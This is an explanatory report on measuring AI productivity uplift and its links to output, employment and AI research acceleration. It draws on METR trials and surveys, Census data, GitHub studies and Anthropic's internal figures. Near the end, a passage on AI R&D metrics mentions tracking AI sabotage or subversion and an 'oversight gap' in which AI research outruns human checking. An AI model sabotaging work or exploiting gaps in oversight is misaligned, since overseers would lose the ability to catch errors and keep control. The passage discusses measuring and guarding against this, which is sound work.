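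These difficulties grow as AI improves. The more a tool helps, the fewer people will agree to work without it, and the more researchers must pay those who do. The heaviest users, whom forecasters most want to study, are the most likely to refuse.

One alternative is to give everyone the same task and compare two AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program that trains a model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

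In this design, nobody has to work without AI, and nobody can hold back tasks. But it measures the gain from one model to the next, not how much faster people are than they would be without AI. It also covers only one task, in which progress is easy to measure and an agent can try many changes on its own. Even so, a 1.8x difference between two models from the same year shows how quickly any uplift figure can go out of date, including the 19% slowdown from early 2025.

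### Why speed overstates value

Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate the value AI adds, because people do different work once AI makes some tasks faster. In the report on its 2026 survey, METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. AI doesn't change the other 36 hours, so without it the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, a speed uplift of 3.9x. But the academic would never have spent three weeks building the website by hand, and it may be worth no more than a few hours of ordinary work.

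A separate note by METR (2026) illustrates the relationship between speed and value with the example of an engineer who writes documents and code changes in an eight-hour day. With AI, the engineer writes code changes five times as fast but documents no faster.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per document | 1 | 1 |
| Hours per code change | 5 | 1 |
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes per day | 0.8 | 4 |

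There are three ways to calculate the engineer's uplift.

- *Uplift on old tasks* asks how much faster the engineer could now do the original day's work. The 4 documents and 0.8 code changes took 8 hours and would now take 4.8, so the uplift is 1.67x.
- *Uplift on new tasks* asks how long the present day's work would have taken without AI. The 4 documents and 4 code changes take 8 hours and would have taken 24, so the uplift is 3x.
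- *Uplift in value* compares what the two days' work is worth. METR assumes that value is the square root of documents times code changes, which rises from √3.2 to √16, so the uplift is 2.24x.

The value uplift always lies between the other two if the engineer spends time in the most valuable way and doing the same mix of work twice is worth twice as much. With AI, the engineer could do the old mix 1.67 times in a day but chose a new mix, which must be worth at least as much, so value has grown by at least 1.67x. Without AI, the engineer could finish only a third of the new mix in a day and chose the old mix instead, so the old mix was worth at least a third of the new one, and value has grown by at most 3x.

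The argument also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task. METR's first trial is a good reason to doubt this, and METR acknowledges that the order could be reversed in practice.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One of them began making personal apps once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would have taken months without AI, so AI saves a great deal of time. But he had built almost no such apps before AI, which suggests that they were not worth much to him.

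When asked questions such as "how much faster are you with AI?", people usually think about the work they do now, so an honest answer gives the uplift on new tasks, the highest of the three figures. The gap between that uplift and the uplift in value widens as AI improves. If the engineer in the example began with equal hours per task and AI only doubled the speed of code changes, the uplift would be 1.5x on new tasks and 1.41x in value, a difference of 6%. If AI made code changes five times as fast, the difference would be 34%.

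### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. Academics and PhD students were the largest group (129), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71), and founders or managers (48). The median respondent reported a speed uplift of 3x. Three questions about value gave lower medians, between 1.4x and 2x. For example, respondents estimated how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them.

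The results fit the theory that speed uplift is higher than value uplift, but METR had expected a larger gap. METR also wrote two of the value questions to get nearly the same answer, but the answers differed noticeably. The survey narrows the median value uplift only to a range of 1.4x to 2x, and the true figure could lie outside it.

The respondents were not a random sample. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, its own contacts and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. About 70% of participants received payment, averaging $200. Those who replied may have had unusually strong views on AI or time to spare, which would bias the estimate in an unknown direction.

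To check whether people were overstating their gains, METR examined the seven respondents who had put their value uplift at 10x or more on at least two questions. It could view the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was sceptical of two others because their descriptions did not match what agents could do. One respondent did seem to have agents producing a great deal of useful work, though METR thought this showed more output than value. METR could not assess the last two.

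METR's employees reported lower value uplift than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that they corrected their answers because they knew about the first trial. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work.

As a different check, METR asked how much salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%, which suggests that they value the tools highly. The result is weak evidence of a productivity gain, because the employer receives most of the benefit and METR had a model estimate the salaries, with some respondents willing to give up more than their estimated pay.

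### Estimating the missing time from transcripts

Another way to avoid asking people to work without AI is to have a model estimate how long the work would have taken. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. To measure the time spent with AI, it divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. Running several agents at once did not add time.

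To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, METR used one model to summarise the transcripts while keeping the code changes in full. A second model then estimated how long an experienced engineer familiar with the project would need to produce the successful parts of the output. METR instructed it to ignore failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. Dividing this estimate by the time spent with AI gave individual savings of between 1.5x and 13x. The person with the 13x saving ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

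METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on real uplift. In a sample of eight code changes by one employee, 3.5 would not have happened without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. People also use Claude Code for the tasks where it helps most. If someone spends four hours with it at 4x and four hours in meetings at 1x, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without it, an overall uplift of 2.5x.

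The model that estimated the time makes mistakes of its own. METR compared it with 34 human estimates and found that it was usually within a factor of two or three, and in most cases too high. There are several likely reasons:

- If a user leaves a session without complaint, the model tends to assume that the task succeeded.
- It reads each transcript separately, so it may count the same work twice when a user starts again in a new session.
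- It imagines a generic experienced engineer, although employees mostly do work in which they specialise and would be faster.
- It may count small steps that exist only because an agent needs them.

The time spent with AI is uncertain too. If a developer types a message at 10:02, reads the agent's code for 40 minutes and types again at 10:42, the method counts two ten-minute windows, or 20 minutes. Careful reviewers can therefore appear to save more time than they do. The method can also overcount, because it counts ten minutes for each message when a developer types one short message an hour while doing something else.

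When METR asked several staff members to estimate their own time savings, every answer was lower than the model's estimate. This does not prove that the people were right, since both kinds of estimate depend on imagining work that never happened. The model's estimates are more consistent, and anyone can use the model on thousands of transcripts, but it will repeat the same error in each of them.

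The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated that Claude could raise productivity by roughly 17%. People regularly used Claude for tasks that made up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and a model estimated that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. A standard economic approximation multiplies the share of work by the natural logarithm of the speed-up, 0.11 × ln 5. METR (2026) objects that the saving applies only to the requests people bring to Claude. A translator may save 80% of the time on one paragraph, but O\*NET's task covers everything from news reports to legal documents, and the translator may still do the difficult ones by hand. Claude's share of the task would then be much smaller than the calculation assumes.

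### Can the same survey track uplift over time?

Surveys are cheap, reach many kinds of workers and can be used inside companies that would never allow an outside trial. They can also cover things that logs don't record, such as the value of the work. Trials are becoming harder to run, so surveys may soon be the only regular source of uplift figures for people who use AI all day. METR recommends using surveys alongside other evidence, and recommends that AI companies survey their own staff with questions about value.

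A biased survey could still show a trend correctly if its error stayed the same. METR asked respondents about their value uplift using identical wording for each date. They estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. If everyone always exaggerated by the same factor, the increase of about 50% from 2025 to 2026 would be correct even if both estimates were too high.

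Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, however, and it is closer to what developers believed at the time than to what METR measured. In the first trial, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, an uplift of about 1.3x, but they took 19% longer with it, an uplift of 0.84x. If the survey respondents exaggerated by the same factor in both years, the real uplift for 2026 would be about 1.3x rather than the 2x they reported. This is only an illustration, because the trial measured a few very experienced developers working on familiar projects, and others may already have gained from AI in 2025.

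The error will also probably change over time. As AI makes more tasks quick to do, answers about speed will overstate value by a growing margin, as in the engineer example. Better questions about value can reduce this problem, but they require people to imagine a month without AI, which becomes harder as they forget what that was like. Respondents in METR's survey had used AI for programming for 19 months on average. Published findings can also change people's answers, and may have done so among METR's staff.

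METR suggests surveying the same people repeatedly, and also asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools. It also proposes taking AI access away from some randomly chosen participants for a month, so that they would have a real reason to think about what it is worth. The forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 can be checked for consistency against what people report then, but both figures are self-reports.

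Researchers would have to ask for estimates in every new trial and compare them with the measured result to learn how the error in people's estimates changes. METR knows of only one field study that has made this comparison with the same people and the same measure, its own trial from early 2025. How much developers misjudge today's agents is therefore unknown.

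## Do usage figures move before output and employment do?

Usage figures would be most useful to forecasters if they changed before output and employment did, but nobody has shown that a usage figure leads total output or employment by a predictable interval. US white-collar employment began to fall when very few businesses reported using AI. Firms' plans to use AI have come about six months before actual use, and developers have written more code within weeks of starting to use it. But people who work faster with AI do not automatically produce more, and a firm that produces more may hire more people or fewer.

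### What a leading indicator has to do

Building permits lead housing construction because builders need a permit before they can start, and economists can check that lead against decades of housing booms and slumps. An AI usage figure would need a similar record to serve as a leading indicator. Output would have to follow AI use by roughly the same interval each time, and the relationship would have to hold in new data as well as in the data researchers used to find it. The figure would also have to give few false alarms, in which usage moved but output did not follow.

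False alarms are common in research on jobs. Anthropic's study of labour market effects cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were at risk of moving abroad. Most of the occupations considered at risk kept growing over the next decade.

A standard test, named after the economist Clive Granger, compares two forecasts of growth in output or employment. The first uses only past growth, and the second adds an earlier change in AI use: y<sub>t</sub> = a + b × y<sub>t−1</sub> + c × x<sub>t−k</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>, where y is growth in the outcome, x is the change in AI use, k is the length of the lead and e is the error. AI use leads the outcome if c differs from zero and the second forecast is more accurate in later periods.

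The Census survey offers very little data for this test. The original wording was used from September 2023 to mid-November 2025, about nine full twelve-week cycles, and the new wording had completed four by the autumn of 2026. With a lead of two cycles, seven pairs of observations remain from the first period and two from the second, and the test has to estimate a, b, c and the best value of k. Joining the two periods would require guessing how much of the jump in November 2025 came from the change in wording.

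AI use has also risen almost without interruption, which makes it hard to test as a leading indicator. It correlates with anything else that rose over the same three years, and it has never fallen for long enough to show whether output would follow.

The effect may also change direction over time. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds a J-curve in profit margins, which dip as firms begin to adopt AI and rise once they have integrated it deeply. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, finds that AI harmed productivity and profitability at first and that gains came later. If that pattern is general, an increase in AI use would be followed by lower productivity in the short run and higher productivity in the long run, and a test that allows only one lag could find no effect.

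Results also depend on when researchers assume that AI became widespread. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels find in their main model that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but this result is less robust when they change the assumed timing.

### Firms' plans and what they did

The easiest usage figure to test is firms' forecast of their own AI use. In the Census survey, businesses report whether they use AI now and whether they think they will in the next six months. The survey's results half a year later show whether they were right.

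| Survey date | Used AI then | Expected to use it within six months | Used AI about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 7% | about 9% | about 9% |
| Late October 2025 | 10% | 14% | Unknown, because the question changed |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 22% | just over 21% |
| Late April 2026 | 19.8% | 23.0% | 24% to 25% |

The first row comes from Allen, the second and fourth from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, and the expectation in the third from Bonney and colleagues. In the second row, firms expected use to rise by 4 points, but nobody can say whether it did because the bureau changed the question three weeks later.

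In the other three rows, firms' plans were off by at most 2 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by about 2, 3 and 5 points. But the plans were only slightly more accurate than extending the existing trend. The rate rose by 2.5 points between mid-November 2025 and late April 2026. Another rise of that size would have brought it to 22.3%, close to the 23.0% that firms expected, and both figures were too low.

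*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, is the most thorough comparison of firms' plans with outcomes. It follows the Census survey from 2023 to 2026. AI use at first grew more slowly than firms had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate, a pattern the economists call a learning curve. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. Starting from 3.7%, the share would have reached at least 4.6% at the expected rate, but it reached about 4.2%.

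According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, businesses predicted their AI use to within 2 percentage points on average. But a prediction of no change over six months would also have come within 2 points, because the national rate rose by only 2.3 points in the year to October 2024 under the old wording.

The Economic Innovation Group notes that expected AI use began to climb faster in August 2024, while current use stayed on its previous trend. Growth in current use sped up about six months later, at the beginning of 2025, which matches the six-month horizon of the survey question on expected use. This is the clearest case so far of one AI figure moving before another, but a single turning point cannot show that the lead is stable.

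The accuracy of firms' predictions varied greatly between industries. Some of that variation must be noise, since the sector figures have standard errors of 1 to 3 points, as large as most of the changes firms predicted. Professional services and finance, the heaviest users outside the information sector, underestimated their own growth between late 2025 and mid-2026.

Both figures describe use, so plans are not direct evidence about output. Highfill and Samuels also tested the link to output, using the reasons businesses gave for adopting AI between 2016 and 2018. Productivity later grew relatively fast in industries where firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Where firms wanted to automate labour, they found no significant fall in labour's contribution to growth, although those industries used more capital and bought fewer services. These firms adopted AI long before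 ChatGPT, and industry averages mix them with many firms that did not use AI, so the test could easily miss a real effect.

### From code to released software

Software is the best place to look for a link between AI use and output because every step of the work leaves a dated record. Programmers save their work in small batches called commits, then bundle commits into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main code. Eventually they publish a release, a version that people can install.

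Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year would have included many people who used AI privately. The table gives the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

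| Output | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Agents that work alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

The last column describes a developer who adopts all three kinds of tool, which few do. Agents that work alone cannot publish a release themselves, so the release figure leaves them out.

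Developers may take up a new tool as a busy period starts, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two products that contain no AI. Activity jumped after people bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, but the effect disappeared within weeks. For Docker, a tool for packaging software, a 23% increase remained. Commits rose 109% with agents that work alongside the developer. That increase is far larger and grew over time, so a busy period can explain only a small part of it.

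The researchers argue that the gains shrink because each stage needs both the previous stage's output and human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, output at each stage is Y = (0.75 × X<sup>−3</sup> + 0.25 × H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>, where X is the previous stage's output and H is human effort, both set to 1 before AI. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 43%. Even if X becomes unlimited, Y rises by only 59%, because people still have to do their part. Applying the formula five times in a row turns 228% more code into 9% more releases, close to the 10% that the researchers observed. They chose the values to fit these same figures, so the match shows that bottlenecks could produce the pattern but does not prove that they did. Agents raise pull requests by more than the formula predicts, which suggests that newer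 tools also help at later stages.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether more software reached users. New apps on Apple's App Store ran at 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 until early 2025 and reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New releases on Google's store, which had been falling for years, rose from 42,000 to about 60,000 a month. But on Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores, the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, written for MIT Sloan, Eastwood attributes the gap to human processes that AI left unchanged.

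On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The researchers conclude that the extra apps are not reaching people in meaningful numbers. The rising share alone does not show this. If the number of new apps grew by more than half over the same period, more of them got at least ten ratings than before, because 21% of 40,000 apps and 14% of 60,000 are both 8,400. The flat totals are stronger evidence, although they cover little more than a year, and apps often take time to find users. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

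These records give a rough order of events. The first widely used coding agent appeared in February 2025. Merged pull requests and new projects on GitHub departed from their long-run trend at about the same time, and the number of new apps picked up from the middle of the year, at most a few months after coding activity did. Downloads had not picked up by early 2026.

### Twice as many code changes in one company

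*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail what happens between writing code and releasing it at one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The firm put no limit on spending for AI tools. The study uses the complete history of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI and how heavily.

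Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The firm reached its target, but only in the tenth month. To estimate AI's share of the increase, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after their first use of AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. By this method, AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, when better models, automated reviewers and pressure to meet the target all arrived. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09. Two stricter methods give increases of only about 14% and 18%, the second not statistically significant.

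Pull requests rose by roughly 12% after a developer first used AI. The average gain was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine, so it mostly levelled off early. Gains varied far more with how much people used the tools than with time. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. Productive developers may use AI more, so these differences do not measure its effect. They do suggest that an adoption rate would poorly predict output, even inside a company where almost everyone uses AI.

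Spending, by contrast, grew much faster than output. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Using spending as a measure of output would have overestimated growth more than tenfold.

The extra pull requests seem to contain real work. Their median size rose from 35 to 61 lines, new features and bug fixes grew faster than maintenance, and longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The firm absorbed them by changing how it checked code. Pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers commented on 21%, down from 39%. Automated tools reviewed 84%, up from 19%.

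Other firms report the same pressure. In a survey of 239 developers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said that more pull requests had needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. That is more reassuring about sudden failures than slow ones, because code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later. The study also has no data on releases, customers or revenue. It shows that intensive AI use was followed by an increase in accepted code in one favourable setting, and the GitHub evidence gives reason to expect much smaller gains at those later stages.

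Company-level data show little effect from AI so far. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds no association between adoption and revenue per employee through 2025. More than 80% of the firms whose executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Neither group's forecasts have the track record that firms' adoption plans have.

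### What payroll records show

Researchers looking for effects on jobs usually compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, because the business cycle and trade policy also affect total employment. The strongest evidence of an effect concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, a large US payroll processor. It finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022, controlling for shocks that affected a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The paper also uses Anthropic's conversation data to separate occupations in which people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those in which they mostly use it to augment their own work, and finds the declines in the first group. This is one of the few results that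 connect a published usage measure directly to employment.

Employment among the youngest software developers has continued to fall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a decline of nearly 20% since 2024 for those aged 22 to 25, though large job losses had not appeared in overall employment data. A third of organisations in the surveys it cites expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, and in almost every business function firms expected larger cuts than they had already made.

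Other studies find little effect. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. The pay and hours results cover people who already had jobs, so they would not capture a fall in hiring, and the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, before agents were common. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations where people use Claude most, and only tentative signs that hiring of young workers in them had slowed. In July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with a May 2025 warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push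 unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years.

These findings are compatible if firms have cut back on hiring without dismissing many people. In the Census supplement, Bonney and colleagues found reductions in headcount at firms that used AI in many business functions, but no link between reductions and the number of tasks workers used it for. This fits the idea that employment changes when a company reorganises around AI, and that individual use makes little difference by itself. The data come from one short period, so they cannot show whether the AI use or the reductions came first.

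A much larger estimate comes from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reports their calculation that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to hires that firms never made and name AI as a possible cause. Unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count, the 1.5 million estimate depends on how fast white-collar work would otherwise have grown.

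### What 58 companies told Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic published interviews with its own customers that describe how such a gap could arise. *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies, including law firms, manufacturers and a trucking business. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two described somebody losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions were at companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from leaving posts empty after people resigned.

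One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it started using an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. Another decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could query its databases themselves with AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, adds that contractors, especially offshore ones, were cut first, and their jobs do not appear on the company's payroll.

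The companies all pay for Claude, and the researchers chose them for variety, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for American business. Managers may also credit AI with savings they would have had to make anyway. The interviews are more useful for describing how AI affects jobs, because they suggest which statistics would move first. Suppose a firm of 100 people finds it needs only 80, and 10% of its staff leave each year. If it stops hiring and dismisses nobody, it has 90 people after one year and 81 after two. Hiring falls to zero in the first month, but headcount takes about two years to adjust, and the unemployment rate may barely change. Many of the people the firm would have hired are beginners, so employment of young workers falls first.

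Anthropic thinks its own workforce might be an early example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior jobs make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before.

### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

Hiring would have slowed in many of these occupations even without AI. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023, which made long projects and fast growth more expensive, particularly for technology companies. Many of those companies also had more staff than they needed after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes affected software and office work most, the occupations most exposed to AI, and both began within a year of ChatGPT's release.

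The timing of the white-collar decline favours these explanations for its first phase. Employment started to fall in April 2023, when AI agents barely existed. Five months later, in the first Census reading, only 3.7% of businesses said they used AI to produce goods or services. Even if the true rate was several times higher, AI was probably doing too little work then to explain a fall across the whole economy.

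The later phase is harder to explain without AI. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, and by then firms had had two years to correct the excesses of the pandemic. If high interest rates and those excesses were the main causes, hiring of young programmers should have started to recover, but their employment fell by nearly another fifth. A weak labour market could still account for some of the fall. Fortune (2025), reporting on a Goldman Sachs analysis of company earnings calls, described job growth as tepid and the labour market as softer than just before the pandemic.

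The pattern by age is limited evidence for any one explanation, because any hiring freeze hurts people who are looking for a first job. The payroll researchers' control for shocks to whole firms is more useful, because it removes the effect of a company shrinking in every department. But it cannot distinguish a company that replaced junior developers with AI from one that stopped hiring them because borrowing costs made new products unattractive, while it went on hiring sales staff.

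Companies' explanations for their layoffs are also weak evidence, because executives may prefer to tell investors about automation than about falling sales. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reports that employers announced over 150,000 layoffs in October 2025 and attributed about 50,000 to AI, but says it is too soon to know how many AI actually caused.

Hiring can fall before AI use rises if managers expect AI to do the work later. The earnings calls in the Goldman Sachs analysis suggested that some managers were already cutting planned posts for this reason. A test of whether employment changes after AI use does would miss this effect of AI.

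### Measured leads so far

| Earlier change | Later change | Interval | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' plans to use AI | Firms' use of AI | About six months | One turning point, and both figures come from the same survey |
| A developer's first use of AI | More pull requests | About 12% at once, 41% after nine months | Developers chose when and how much to use it |
| Spread of coding agents from February 2025 | More new apps | A few months | Apps are a small part of all software |
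| More new apps | More downloads or ratings | None by early 2026 | Little more than a year of data |
| Firms' use of AI | Higher revenue per employee | No link through 2025 | Early costs may hide later gains |
| Firms' use of AI | Lower white-collar employment | None: the fall began first | Interest rates and pandemic hiring |

The intervals in the first three rows are all under a year, and they connect closely related changes, such as a plan to use AI and its execution, or the use of a coding tool and the code it writes. A forecaster can therefore use the Census question on plans to estimate adoption half a year ahead, with an error of perhaps 2 points. Effects on output in the wider economy also depend on obstacles such as review, testing and customers' limited attention, and how fast firms remove these has little to do with how many people use AI. New hires in exposed occupations are likely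 to respond well before total employment or unemployment, but researchers would still need to compare firms that face the same interest rates and demand and differ mainly in how much work they have handed over to AI.

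## What do records and surveys inside AI companies show about AI speeding up AI research?

In October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That spring, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024. METR, which studied the company from the inside for eleven weeks, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. These figures are compatible because they measure different things, namely researchers' speed, the amount of code and the models' progress. Takeoff forecasters care most about the models' progress, and AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds it up.

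### Why forecasters watch so few people

Forecasters pay more attention to a few thousand people at the leading AI companies than to the 1.2 million businesses in the Census sample, because these people's work is part of the research loop in which better models help build the next ones.

AI company employees also use new models before anyone else. Data on customers' spending and conversations don't cover unreleased models, although these may already be helping to build the next ones. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could track this early use at Anthropic because it knew the date each model became available to most employees.

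Early access also makes these employees a poor guide to other workplaces. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that its engineers are in a privileged position because they have the newest tools and help build them, but thought their experience might still show other industries what to expect.

### Metrics for automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes what AI companies could measure. It divides AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Most existing evidence comes from benchmarks, which mainly test software engineering. The table lists metrics the paper recommends, with what each could show and where it could mislead.

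| Metric | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could take over a kind of work | Real projects have obstacles that tests leave out |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | How much AI adds on the same task | Expensive, and soon out of date |
| Staff surveys | Whether safety teams gain as much as other teams | People misjudge their own speed |
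| Researchers' time allocation | Which work people have stopped doing themselves | Requires time tracking |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much judgement people hand over | Companies may disagree about what counts as high-stakes |
| Headcount, compute distribution and capital share of spending | Whether money moves from staff to machines | Chip prices and hiring plans also affect it |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How far the company trusts its agents | Permission is not use |
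| Reviews of past oversight and records of AI subversion | Whether people catch errors and sabotage | Incidents that nobody notices are missing |

Chan and colleagues think no single metric is enough. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the combination is more worrying than either change alone. They are especially interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can grow even if AI makes fewer mistakes per experiment, because it may run many more experiments than people can check.

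The paper also recommends that companies measure safety research separately. Safety is harder to measure than capability, so AI may be worse at improving it, and a company could then build dangerous abilities faster than it learns to control them. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

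### Tests of Claude as a researcher

Anthropic has published results for several of these metrics. In one test, which it repeats with each new model, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

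In another project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored attempts on a scale where 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% matched the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

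Claude's ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices. It preferred the model's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments.

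All three tests have a clear goal and a score. They show that AI could take over a growing part of research, but they don't show how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and estimated that it raised their productivity by 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so Claude mostly augmented their work.

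The respondents also said that 27% of the Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. If these shares apply to output, this extra work made up 16% of everything they produced (0.59 × 0.27). With output at 1.5 times its old level, the extra work equals 24% of the old output, or about half of the gain.

Two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, then relied on surveys of fewer than 20 people. According to *wunan's shortform*, one system card gave a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x among power users. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. If 17 people say 2x and one says 20x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3x.

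In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Mythos Preview. The company asked how much more they produced than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about 4x, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. The AI Futures Project cites a geometric mean of 4x for April 2026, which probably comes from the same poll.

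By October, Anthropic staff were voting with emoji reactions in the company's Slack, and on average they said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

| Date | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Gain in productivity from Claude | 1.5x (mean) |
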